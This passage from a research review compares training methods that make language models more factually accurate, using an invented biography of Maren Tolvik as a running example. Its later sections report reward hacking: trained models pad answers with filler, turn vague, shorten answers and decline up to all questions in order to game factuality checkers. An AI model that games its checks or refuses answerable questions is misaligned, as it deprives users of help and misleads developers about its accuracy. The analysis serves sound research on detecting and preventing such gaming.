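| None, but with documents to consult | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Imitating its own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Imitating biographies written with documents | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO on its own biographies, ranked by FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO preferring biographies written with documents | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

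Training on the more accurate biographies, which were written with documents, produced less accurate models. Lin and colleagues attribute this to facts in those biographies that the model had never learned. They argue that training on a few hundred examples can't teach the model thousands of new facts, but can make it more likely to state things it hasn't learned.

FLAME therefore trains a model to imitate its own answers when a request calls for facts, and human answers otherwise. In the preference stage, one set of pairs rewards following instructions and another rewards factual precision. With Llama-2 70B, FLAME scored 5.6 points higher on biographies than standard training did, and on general requests a judge preferred its answers 51.2% of the time. Most of the biography advantage came from the imitation stage. According to the published scores that Amatya and colleagues list, FLAME's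 score fell from 49.5 after imitation to 47.9 after preference training, while the standard model's fell from 44.7 to 42.3.

FactAlign labels single answers instead of pairs. An answer counts as desirable if its F1@100 is above the model's own average, and a second term in the loss applies the same idea to each sentence. The model writes new answers between rounds of training, which keeps the examples more current.

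A preferred answer can still contain errors, and ordinary DPO makes those errors more likely along with the rest of the answer. If a biography of Tolvik with three fabrications is preferred to one with five, the model learns to repeat the three, including the invented Sørland Medal. *Mask-DPO* (2025) describes a way to avoid this, in which a model labels each sentence as correct or incorrect, and training uses only the correct sentences of the preferred answer and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one.

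### Scoring fresh answers

Stored answers contain the mistakes of the model that wrote them, and the model in training may soon make different ones. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the checker scores answers from the current model. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely.

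*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026) applied this kind of training to long answers. It studied reasoning models, whose developers had used reinforcement learning mostly for mathematics and code. On six sets of long-answer questions, DeepSeek-R1's precision was 10 points below that of DeepSeek-V3, a similar model without that training, and QwQ-32B's was 13 points below that of Qwen 2.5 32B.

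Their reward, in a method that Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO, has three terms:

> reward = S / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μ J

S is the number of supported claims and T the number of all claims, both according to VeriScore.

- **Smoothed precision**, S / (T + 1), is close to ordinary precision. The extra 1 prevents division by zero when an answer has no claims. It also gives longer answers a small advantage, since a perfect answer earns 0.50 with one claim and 0.98 with fifty.
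- **Detail**, log(1 + S), grows with the number of supported claims, but each new claim adds less than the one before.
- **Relevance**, J, is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one written by the starting model, and 0 otherwise.

An answer that isn't in the required format, with the reasoning marked off from the final text, gets −1.

Tolvik's biography has 7 supported claims out of 10, so its smoothed precision is 7/11, or 0.64. With λ = 0.01 the detail term adds 0.02, and with μ = 0.1 a favorable comparison adds 0.10, for a total of 0.76. Removing the three fabrications would raise the smoothed precision to 7/8 and the total to about 1.00. For their main model, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues set λ to 0, which removed the detail term, so only the smoothing or the judge could push the model toward longer answers.

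The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, too slow for scoring thousands of answers during training. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by sending all the sentences of an answer to the extracting model in one batch, running the searches concurrently, and then judging all the claims in another batch. The total amount of work is about the same, so the speed comes from hardware. Eight copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did the checking on 32 GPUs, in addition to the 40 used to train an 8-billion-parameter model.

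Llama 4 wrote 7,000 prompts that resembled real users' questions but needed factual answers. The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two stages. In the first, the model wrote ten answers with reasoning to each of 3,000 prompts, and the researchers trained it to imitate the most precise one. In the second, they used reinforcement learning on the other 4,000 prompts, with the model writing four new answers to each. For comparison, they also trained a DPO version on stored answers to these prompts, pairing answers of similar length that differed in precision. The table shows averages over the six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred a model's answer to the starting model's.

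| Model | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| After imitation | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| After imitation and DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| After imitation and GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Precision rose by 23.1 points and the number of supported claims by 23%, so the model did not become more accurate by giving less information. Supported claims per answer rose only from 36.8 to 37.2 on LongFact, a set of questions about concepts and objects, but from 7.8 to 20.2 on the hard questions of a set called Factory.

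DPO reached almost the same precision as GRPO, but GRPO's answers had a higher win rate with the judge. Most of that difference seems to come from the relevance term in the reward, since GRPO's win rate was 43.5% when precision was the only reward.

The researchers also used VeriScore to measure these results. For the final test, they used its original version, with different models extracting and judging claims, which makes it less likely that the trained model had merely learned the quirks of one verifier. But both versions follow the same procedure, and nobody checked the answers by hand.

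### An all-or-nothing reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues published their binary reward in October 2025. Before training, they searched Google for up to ten web pages related to each prompt and stored them. During training, a retrieval program picked the eight stored passages that best matched the answer. The verifier, Qwen3-32B, then checked the whole answer against those passages for contradictions. Because it did not check each claim separately, it was two to four times as fast as VeriScore.

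An answer receives a reward of 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction with the passages and 0 otherwise, so a claim that isn't covered in the passages doesn't lower the reward. For example, if the passages give Tolvik's birth year as 1911 but don't mention medals or books, correcting the year in her biography would raise its reward from 0 to 1, even though the two fabrications about medals and books would remain. An answer of "I don't know" also receives a reward of 1.

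A second term keeps the model from drifting too far:

> objective = average reward − β × divergence from the starting model

The divergence measures how much the two models' probabilities for the same text differ. A model could score 1 every time by saying almost nothing, so the objective penalizes divergence. The easiest way to raise the objective is then to keep most of an answer and drop or qualify the doubtful parts. The researchers also stopped training if the model's score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%.

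The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. The first three columns of figures give the share of claims in long answers that were wrong, and the fourth gives the share of short questions answered wrongly. AlpacaEval measures general chat quality, and higher scores are better.

| Training | Biographies | WildHallucination | Long-answer average | Short questions | AlpacaEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
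| None | 76.2% | 47.6% | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| DPO | 66.9% | 39.8% | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| Quality judge as reward | 80.4% | 50.3% | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore as reward | 51.7% | 29.5% | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary reward | 45.8% | 29.2% | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The paper's introduction says that the hallucination rate in long answers fell from 76.2% to 45.8%, but those figures are for biographies alone. The average over both tests fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. Both are relative reductions of about 40%. The abstract also reports 44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers on PopQA and GPQA, two sets of short questions. Those figures are percentage points, and the relative reductions were 62% and 43%.

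For long answers from Qwen3-8B, the binary reward reduced errors only slightly more than VeriScore did, and on WildHallucination the two were practically equal. Its main advantage was that chat quality hardly changed, whereas with VeriScore it fell by 23%. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, the binary reward had a larger advantage on errors, cutting the long-answer error rate to 37.7%, against 46.9% for VeriScore, but the gap in chat quality was smaller.

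The continuous reward in this comparison appears to have been VeriScore alone, without the relevance term that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had added because precision alone made answers worse. The result therefore doesn't show that a binary reward beats their full formula.

Training with the binary reward shortened biographies from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly everything the model dropped was wrong. On PopQA, the model learned to decline 55% of the questions. Its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, but it answered fewer questions correctly overall, about 18 per 100 instead of 20. When the researchers told it to guess anyway, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training, so it had learned to withhold answers without gaining or losing knowledge.

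A binary reward often gives a model no training signal. Suppose a model writes four biographies of Tolvik. If one passes, GRPO makes that one more likely and the others less likely. If all four fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, show mathematically that when correct answers are rare, the training signal is almost always zero, with occasional large jumps, and that a model which always gives the same wrong answer gets no signal to change. To address this, they also score each sentence of the reasoning, giving 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. They tested this on mathematics and question answering, not on long factual answers.

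*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter version, where an answer earns 1 only if reference documents support every claim. An answer that mentioned Tolvik's medal would fail this test. Wang and colleagues also subtract up to 0.2 for answers with little information and 0.2 for garbled or repetitive text.

In tests on LongFact, the share of Qwen3-4B's claims that were correct rose from 89.9% to 97.3%, while the number of claims per answer fell from 22.6 to 14.7. Each answer had about two fewer wrong claims and six fewer correct ones. On biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 28.7% to 75.7% and their number rose from about 4.8 to 6.1, but the model also declined about 30% of the requests. A strict reward seems to remove more useful content when the model was mostly right to begin with.

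### Training without searches

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, did all the searching before training. In their method, KLCF, the model first answers each prompt eight times. A program extracts the claims and checks them against a copy of Wikipedia. Once duplicates and unimportant claims are removed, the supported claims become a checklist for that prompt. The supported and refuted claims are also used to train a small model that estimates from the wording alone whether a claim is true.

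During training, another model compares each new answer with the checklist and marks every item as consistent, contradictory or missing. The factual part of the reward is:

> ¼ × consistent / all items + ¼ × consistent / (consistent + contradictory) + ½ × average truth estimate

Suppose the checklist for Tolvik has eight items, and her biography matches six, contradicts one (her birth year) and omits one. The first fraction is then 6/8 and the second is 6/7. The medal and the book aren't on the checklist, so only the truth estimate can count against them. Smaller terms reward general quality and the right format and penalize excessive length.

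Scoring an answer with KLCF took 2.0 seconds, compared with about 11 for FActScore or VeriScore on the same equipment. KLCF first required 20 hours of preparation, which later training runs can reuse. Training the base version of Qwen2.5-14B, which had learned only to predict text, with KLCF raised its FActScore from 46.8% to 61.2%. Using FActScore itself as the reward raised it to 54.8%.

KLCF's advantage was less clear when training began from a reasoning version of the model. The FActScore reward gave a higher FActScore than KLCF, 57.6% against 55.7%, but its answers contained fewer facts. On a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles, KLCF had an F1@32 of 0.651 and the FActScore reward 0.510. Adding a bonus for the number of claims raised the FActScore reward's result to 0.610, so most of KLCF's lead came from rewarding completeness in some form rather than from the checklist.

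KLCF can't teach a model new facts, because the checklist contains only claims the model already produced. Li and colleagues chose this deliberately. They acknowledge that limiting the checklist to the model's own knowledge could reinforce its mistakes, though the Wikipedia check should remove some of them.

### Teaching a model what it knows

Other methods train a model to recognize which of its statements are reliable. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this without reinforcement learning. A reasoning model answers a question, and VeriScore checks each step of its reasoning. Steps with enough supported claims are labeled "reliable" and the rest "unreliable". GPT-5 then rewrites the answer, removing or toning down whatever came from unreliable steps and adding nothing new. Finally, the model learns to produce the reasoning, the labels and the rewritten answer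 itself.

In a sample of 1,000 answers, rewriting raised precision from 67.8% to 79.8%, and GPT-5 classified 96% of the new versions as adding nothing to the original answer or reasoning. On five sets of long-answer questions, training raised Llama-3.1-8B's average F1@K from 61.5 to 71.8, with the largest gain on biographies. Smaller Qwen3 models improved further when a larger model trained in the same way corrected their output word by word during generation. The Qwen3 models' final answers were 56% to 63% shorter.

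KnowRL and FAITH, both published in 2026, aim for similar self-knowledge but use short questions with known answers. KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining, and it also gives points for format and for facts in the reasoning. If an answer has probability p of being correct, attempting it earns an average of 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points. This is more than the 1 point for declining only if p is above two-thirds, so the model should decline whenever it is less sure than that.

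FAITH samples several answers to each question and uses their consistency and semantic entropy to estimate whether the model knows the answer. It adds this estimate to the prompt and also uses it in computing the reward, which ranges from −2 to 2.

### An independent test of five methods

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH. They first rebuilt each method in its original setting, as far as the released material allowed, but none reproduced in full.

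| Result | Published | Reproduced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FLAME: gain in FActScore over standard training | 5.6 points | 2.6 points |
| FLAME: win rate against standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, retrained: change in F1@100 | +24.8 points | −2.6 points |
| KnowRL, released model: accuracy on attempted questions | 1.9% to 4.6% | 2.0% to 5.7% |
| FactGRPO: precision on biographies | 25.9% to 47.1% | 35.8% to 36.9% |
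| FactGRPO: supported claims per biography | 10.3 to 14.8 | 12.1 to 10.9 |
| FAITH: average gain in precision | 1.2 points | 0.3 points |

Some of the failures have likely explanations. The FactAlign run left out a set of general training data, and the original paper also found no gain without that data. FLAME released no code or reward models, so the reproduction used substitutes. The table compares versions of FAITH without the final retrieval step, because the data for that step arrived too late.

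KnowRL's result reproduced, but it is less meaningful than it seems because the score excludes questions that the model declines. The released model declined 93% of them, compared with 10% for its starting model. It answered two out of 500 questions correctly, while the starting model answered nine.

Amatya and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and compared the results using the same questions and checker. The last column gives the share of correct answers on TruthfulQA.

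| Training | Biography precision | Supported claims | Alpaca-Fact precision | Supported claims | TruthfulQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.1% | 12.0 | 61.8% | 19.9 | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 33.8% | 10.6 | 62.1% | 18.2 | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 34.3% | 11.7 | 59.8% | 18.1 | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 28.1% | 11.3 | 58.2% | 20.8 | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 34.2% | 10.1 | 62.4% | 17.6 | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 37.4% | 0.4 | 10.1% | 0.1 | 17.0% |

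No method substantially improved on the untrained model. FAITH's precision on biographies was slightly higher, but only because its answers had shrunk to about three words. The only other significant gain was FactGRPO's on biographies, where F1@20 rose by 0.017 after a filter had removed irrelevant claims. Methods that score fresh answers did no better than those that rank stored ones. In both groups, the final stage of training added little to the changes made by the earlier imitation stage.

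These results are weak evidence against FactGRPO as published. Amatya and colleagues ran 400 steps of reinforcement learning instead of about 3,700, and they trained a small set of added weights rather than the whole model. The average reward barely changed during training, so the model may not have had time to learn.

Shorter reinforcement learning can't explain the whole gap, though. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reported that the imitation stage alone raised precision on Alpaca-Fact from 60.2% to 70.1%. The reproduction used the same released examples, but its precision stayed at about 62% after this stage. The added weights may have been too limited even for imitation. In 40% of its Alpaca-Fact answers, the reproduced model also failed to use the format it had learned.

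The comparison is limited to one model with 8 billion parameters. Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs. They used smaller training budgets than the original ones for most methods, and did not test the binary reward, KLCF or Luo and colleagues' method.

Luo and colleagues retrained models with the VeriScore reward and with the binary reward, as comparisons for their own method. The table shows the average F1@K on their five sets of questions.

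| Model | Untrained | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

Both rewards clearly helped Llama but did almost nothing for the two smaller Qwen3 models, for which Chen, Asai and colleagues had reported large reductions in errors. The findings may be compatible, because a model that makes fewer errors but gives shorter answers can have the same F1@K. Luo and colleagues also had less reason to tune these rewards than their own method.

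## Gaming the checker, and whether it can be prevented

A model's score can rise during training because its answers became more truthful, or because they came to suit the checker better. The second case is called reward hacking, or gaming for short. The model doesn't have to intend this, because training makes high-scoring answers more likely regardless of why they scored well.

The table lists six ways a model can raise its score without becoming more truthful, with examples based on Maren Tolvik's biography. The last column shows whether researchers have seen each behavior in models trained for factual accuracy.

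| Way to gain score | Example | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saying less | "Maren Tolvik was a Norwegian chemist." | Observed |
| Refusing | "I don't know enough about her to say." | Observed |
| Padding with filler claims | Ten true remarks about Norway | Observed |
| Changing the subject | One line about Tolvik, then a page on how iron rusts | Observed |
| Becoming vague | "She worked on important problems of her time." | Observed |
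| Inventing what no document can contradict | The Sørland Medal | Follows from the design of some rewards |

### Saying less and refusing

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues point out that a model can reach perfect precision far more easily with one correct fact than with fifty. Rewards that judge the whole answer at once favor short answers even more. Wang, Yang and colleagues gave an answer 1 point if evidence supported every claim and subtracted up to 0.2 if it said little. A one-line answer that is certain to pass therefore scores 0.8 after the full deduction. A detailed answer avoids the deduction, but it scores higher on average only if its chance of containing no unsupported claim is above 80%. If each claim has a 5% chance of failing, an answer with more than four claims falls below that threshold.

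In their tests, Qwen3-4B's biographies shrank from 16.6 claims to 5.2 in one version of the training and to 8.0 in another. They tried three ways to stop the shrinking, and each had drawbacks. The share of biographies without a false claim rose from 5% to 44%, but the 44% counts refusals as correct. The model refused about 30% of requests, so only about 14% seem to have produced a fully correct biography.

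The FAITH model that Amatya and colleagues trained gave the shortest answers. Its biographies averaged 3 words, compared with 274 for the untrained model. This was probably not gaming, because the length had already fallen to 3 words before reinforcement learning began, in the imitation stage, where the model learned from short reference answers. The reward then did nothing to make the answers longer.

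KnowRL's reward is higher on average for refusing than for answering whenever the model's chance of being right is below two-thirds. In four of Amatya and colleagues' KnowRL runs, the model ended up refusing 97% to 100% of the training questions. In one of them, the refusal rate over successive fifths of training was 7%, 14%, 34%, 93% and 97%. Another run used the same reward but started with an imitation stage and changed the model more slowly, and its refusal rate stayed near 0.2%. So the reward alone doesn't determine whether a model games it.

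Refusing to answer is not always gaming the checker. The released KnowRL model declined most of its 500 test questions and gave about 33 wrong answers, while its starting model gave about 440. Someone who prefers no answer to a wrong one would call that an improvement, although the released model also gave fewer right answers.

Models also learn to refuse before they learn to answer more accurately. When Wang, Yang and colleagues trained MiMo-7B, its wrong answers to trivia questions fell steeply in the first 40 steps, and its accuracy rose noticeably only afterward. A developer who stops training early may get most of the increase in refusals but little of the gain in accuracy.

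Refusing to answer does not help a model under F1@K, which also counts supported claims. Luo and colleagues tested models that abstain when they are likely to be wrong. Qwen3-8B's average score fell from 65.6 to 30.2, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 61.5 to 24.2.

### Padding and changing the subject

A model can game a checker that rewards supported claims by making trivially true ones. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT to state something obviously true about the footballer Adil Rami and repeat it in different words. ChatGPT wrote that he is a professional player, is part of a squad and plays in a league. The researchers report that models can exceed 80% on FActScore this way without conveying any substantial knowledge.

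ChatGPT repeated itself because the researchers asked it to. Repetition has little effect on the score in ordinary answers. *DnDScore* (2024) reports that removing duplicates changed FActScore by at most two percent for every splitting method it tested except one, where the change was almost four percent.

Models trained on a checker's verdicts have padded their answers without being instructed to. In an early experiment, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes is. It answered that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. VeriScore would rate this answer as detailed and precise.

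They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different parts of their reward switched on. The win rate again comes from GPT-4o comparing each model's answers with the starting model's. All figures are averages over six sets of questions.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
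| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

A developer who looked only at precision and the number of supported claims would choose the model trained for precision and detail, whose answers GPT-4o rated lowest. A model that makes more claims normally has to include some it is less likely to get right, so precision should fall, but here it rose by almost five points. The researchers read the answers and found more general statements that were true but less relevant to the question.

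At the low weight, the detail term adds only about 0.002 to the reward when the number of supported claims rises from 30 to 38, so some of the difference between those two models may be chance. The effect of the relevance term is easier to believe, because it raised the win rate both with and without the detail term. It lowered precision by 1.6 points compared with rewarding precision alone. However, GPT-4o judged overall quality rather than relevance, and the relevance term had trained the model to score well with a similar judge.

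Amatya and colleagues also found that the FactGRPO reward rises with the number of filler claims in a biography, which they call reward hacking. A model could game the reward this way, but they did not show that theirs learned to. FactGRPO's biographies contained filler less often than those of any other method that wrote long answers. The relevance filter removed 11% of FactGRPO's supported claims in biographies and 25% on general questions, compared with 12% and 20% for the untrained model. Training therefore increased padding only slightly, if at all.

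The average answer from their retrained FactAlign model fell from 705 words to 593, while the number of claims per 100 words rose from 7.7 to 10.0. This looks like gaming of the training target, F1@100, which rewards supported claims up to 100. But F1@100 fell, because unsupported claims increased faster than supported ones.

### Vague claims and unanswerable inventions

A checker that gives vague and specific claims the same weight rewards vagueness. For example, "Maren Tolvik was born in the early twentieth century" is true, but "Maren Tolvik was born in 1908" is false. Chen, Asai and colleagues compared answers from models trained with VeriScore and with their binary reward. The VeriScore model tended to write superficial, high-level text, while the binary-reward model gave structured answers with many details. They give examples but no count, so it isn't clear how common the vagueness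 was.

Like refusing, vagueness can be honest. A model that doesn't know Tolvik's exact birth year should give only the period. The model is gaming the checker if it could have given the right year but left it out because a vaguer claim was safer.

Jiang and colleagues built a filter, CORE, that makes both repetition and vagueness less profitable. For each kind of question it starts from a list of statements that are almost always true, such as "this person exists" or "this person is famous". It then weights each claim by how surprising it would be to someone who knew only those statements:

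> weight of a claim = −log P(claim, given the obvious statements)

CORE considers sets of claims in which no claim entails another, and picks the set with the highest total weight. If the claim that Tolvik was a chemist appears ten times in the answer, at most one copy counts. But this weighting alone would not remove the remarks about Norway, because they are surprising and don't repeat each other. Jiang and colleagues suggest multiplying each weight by a relevance score of 0 or 1, which makes the result depend on another model's judgment.

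A separate problem is that the checker passes fabricated claims that no document can contradict. The binary reward that Chen, Asai and colleagues used has this gap. They found the verifier's documents before training by searching for the reference answer to each prompt, so nobody searches for details the model invents later, such as a medal.

Their models show no sign of having learned to exploit this. The tests after training counted every unsupported claim as an error, so extra fabrications would have raised the count. Instead, Qwen3-8B's unsupported claims fell from about 21 per biography to about 5.

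### What an ungameable checker would need

The case for a checker that no model can game rests on four premises:

1. The extractor finds every claim in the answer.
2. The evidence supports true claims and no others.
3. The score captures what users want from an answer.
4. The verifier stays accurate on answers from a model trained against it.

If all four held, a model could raise its score only by giving better answers.

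The first premise is false for current extractors. In Metropolitansky and Larson's comparison, VeriScore missed 44% of the verifiable material, so training could favor wording that the extractor misses. For example, "Start with Tolvik's textbook, *Iron in Cold Water*" is advice, and if the extractor skips advice, the checker may never verify that the book exists. No study covered here reports a model learning to do this. A verifier that reads the whole answer at once doesn't need an extractor, but it has to find every error without one.

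The third premise fails too, as the Leon Wildes answer and the falling win rates show. Amatya and colleagues also tested it by scoring every model's answers with every method's reward, adjusted for length. If the rewards all measured factual accuracy, they should have ranked the answers similarly, but they didn't. FLAME's reward scored the untrained model's answers above FLAME's own. KnowRL's and FAITH's rewards scored FLAME's answers above the untrained model's, although no benchmark did. FactGRPO's reward scored FactGRPO's answers highest, but only because the others failed its format check.

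Researchers have tested the fourth premise least. They usually measure a verifier's accuracy on ordinary answers, but training selects for answers the verifier wrongly approves. Suppose a verifier wrongly approves 6 of every 100 fabrications. If training makes fabrications of that kind ten times as common and leaves the other 94 as they were, the verifier will approve 60 of every 154, or 39%, even though the verifier itself has not changed.

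When Chen, Asai and colleagues replaced their pass-or-fail verdict with a rating from 0 to 10 by the same verifier, the verifier gave higher ratings to certain styles of writing, and the model learned to exploit that. Human checks of the trained model's answers could measure this kind of exploitation, but Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did none because of the cost.

### Support or no contradiction

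The second premise creates a dilemma that better models can't fully resolve. When the evidence neither supports nor contradicts a claim, a checker that requires support penalizes true but obscure claims, while one that penalizes only contradictions lets fabrications through.

Let p be the probability that a claim is true, s the chance that a search finds support for it if it is true, and c the chance that a search finds a contradiction if it is false. Assuming that the verifier reads the evidence correctly and the evidence itself is accurate, the chance that a claim counts as an error is:

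> when the checker demands support: 1 − p × s
>
> when the checker punishes only contradictions: (1 − p) × c

The table applies these formulas to three claims about Tolvik, with invented probabilities.

| Claim | p | s | c | Error if support is required | Error if only contradictions count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A well-documented birth year, fairly certain | 90% | 95% | 80% | 15% | 8% |
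| An obscure teaching post, almost certain | 95% | 20% | 5% | 81% | Under 1% |
| An invented medal | 0% | – | 5% | 100% | 5% |

If the checker penalizes unsupported claims, the model scores best by leaving out the teaching post, even though it is almost certainly true. This kind of reward also pushes a model toward the topics people have written about most, which may be why the model moved from Leon Wildes to immigration law. If the checker penalizes only contradicted claims, the invented medal is less likely to lower the score than a birth year that is probably right.

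Changing the penalty for claims the evidence doesn't address won't solve this. The passages the verifier receives will usually mention neither the teaching post nor the medal, so any rule that depends only on those passages has to treat the two claims alike. An intermediate penalty will be too harsh for one claim or too lenient for the other. Searching more widely helps because it leaves fewer claims unaddressed, though many of Song and colleagues' claims stayed unsettled even after a web search.

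How the checker combines its verdicts also matters. Suppose the evidence contradicts only Tolvik's birth year. If the reward is the share of claims without a contradiction, her biography scores 9 out of 10, and adding ten more invented medals would raise that to 19 out of 20. Chen, Asai and colleagues tried a reward of this kind, and the model exploited it with true but less relevant statements rather than inventions. Under their binary reward, adding medals gains nothing, because the answer fails if the year is wrong and passes if it is corrected, with or without the medals. The binary reward doesn't encourage new inventions, but it gives the model little incentive to remove those it already makes.

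### Binary rewards and early stopping

A binary reward also removes the incentive to pad, because an additional claim can make an answer fail but can never make it pass. For the same reason, the reward itself doesn't encourage a model to say more than the minimum.

Chen, Asai and colleagues argue that a binary reward resists gaming because it gives no partial credit for changes in style, but their own experiments suggest that a binary reward is not enough. When they made VeriScore binary with a threshold of 0.5, training still reduced the quality of the answers. Rating the whole answer from 0 to 10 also failed. Only a pass-or-fail verdict on the whole answer worked well.

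Even that combination needed a strong enough penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a penalty weight of 0.001, the model gamed the binary reward by giving very short, uninformative answers, but with 0.003 its answers stayed informative. The main training of the 8-billion-parameter model used 0.001 without this problem, so the right value seems to depend on the model. A developer may have to find it by trial and error.

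Their second safeguard was to stop early if the score on any general test fell by more than 10%. This limits only the damage from gaming that those tests can measure. A model could invent more uncheckable medals and still do well in mathematics, programming and chat.

Early stopping also complicates the comparison with VeriScore. The model trained with VeriScore lost 23% on AlpacaEval and 20% on another chat test, far more than the rule allows. Either the researchers didn't apply the rule to that model, or they checked too late. Stopping it earlier would probably have preserved more of its quality but left more errors. The researchers also used the general tests to decide when to stop, so good results on those tests are weaker evidence that the binary reward is harmless.

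The binary reward is still a reasonable choice, since it takes little compute and leaves little room for padding. But Luo and colleagues retrained models with each reward and found almost no difference in F1@K.

### Why rewarding consistency favors repetition

A developer could do without documents by rewarding a model for agreeing with itself, since facts the model knows well tend to recur across samples, but the design of this reward causes a serious flaw.

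Suppose a model gives Tolvik's birth year as 1908 half the time, 1911 in 30% of samples and 1905 in 20%. If the reward for an answer is the share of samples that agree with it, these answers earn 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The average reward is:

> 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

Only 1908 earns an above-average reward, so GRPO trains the model to say 1908 more often, which raises the reward for saying it. The process ends when the model says 1908 every time, earning the full reward and no longer giving the correct year, 1911.

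The reward removes errors where the model's most common answer is right and entrenches them where it is wrong. Comparing samples afterward can't reveal the entrenched errors.

Scoring consistency once, before training, avoids most of this feedback. FactTune did this by using a model to score stored answers. The scores still favored the most common answer, but they didn't rise as the trained model repeated itself. Rewarding refusal when samples disagree could also help, if the model learns to refuse. FAITH's reward does this, but the version that Amatya and colleagues trained almost never refused on FAITH's own four test sets, even though it had classed 17% to 56% of the questions as unknown. This may be because it imitated short answers.

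### When a reward cannot be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether it can ever be safe to optimize a proxy without limit. A proxy is the reward that a developer actually uses in place of the true reward. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. For a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model's probabilities for that token.

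The value of a policy is its expected total reward:

> J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. F(s, a) is how often the policy π is expected to do so, with later steps counting less. Two rewards are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite ways:

> J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and a change that raises the proxy can never lower the true value.

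This is a very strict condition. Suppose a model can give three answers about Tolvik, and a checker ranks them in the right order.

| Answer | True value | Checker's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full and accurate | 10 | 10 |
| Short | 5 | 9 |
| Padded | 2 | 5 |

A model that always gives the short answer has a true value of 5 and a score of 9. A model that gives the full answer half the time and the padded one half the time has a true value of 6 and a score of 7.5. The checker gives a higher score to the model that is worse for the user, so it is hackable even though it ranks individual answers correctly.

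Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general case. Their first theorem covers any set of policies with room to adjust the probabilities slightly in every direction. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's value under each reward is linear in F, so unless the two rewards increase in exactly the same direction, some small change raises one and lowers the other. Looking only at policies that already score well doesn't help, because that set has the same room for adjustment.

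If there are only finitely many policies to choose from, however, a second theorem guarantees that some unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding a condition that the original proof used without stating, which is that the policies' values of F must not all lie on a single line. A developer who uses a checker only to choose among a few finished models is in this finite case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the developer's particular checker is one of the unhackable proxies.

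Skalse and colleagues use a cleaning robot to show what a safe proxy can leave out. The robot can clean any combination of three equally valuable rooms: an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A proxy that rewards cleaning only two of them is unhackable, but one that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. Roughly, a proxy may omit details only if all of them together matter no more than any one thing it includes. A checker that ignores relevance fails this test, since a user would rather have one relevant fact than ten irrelevant ones.

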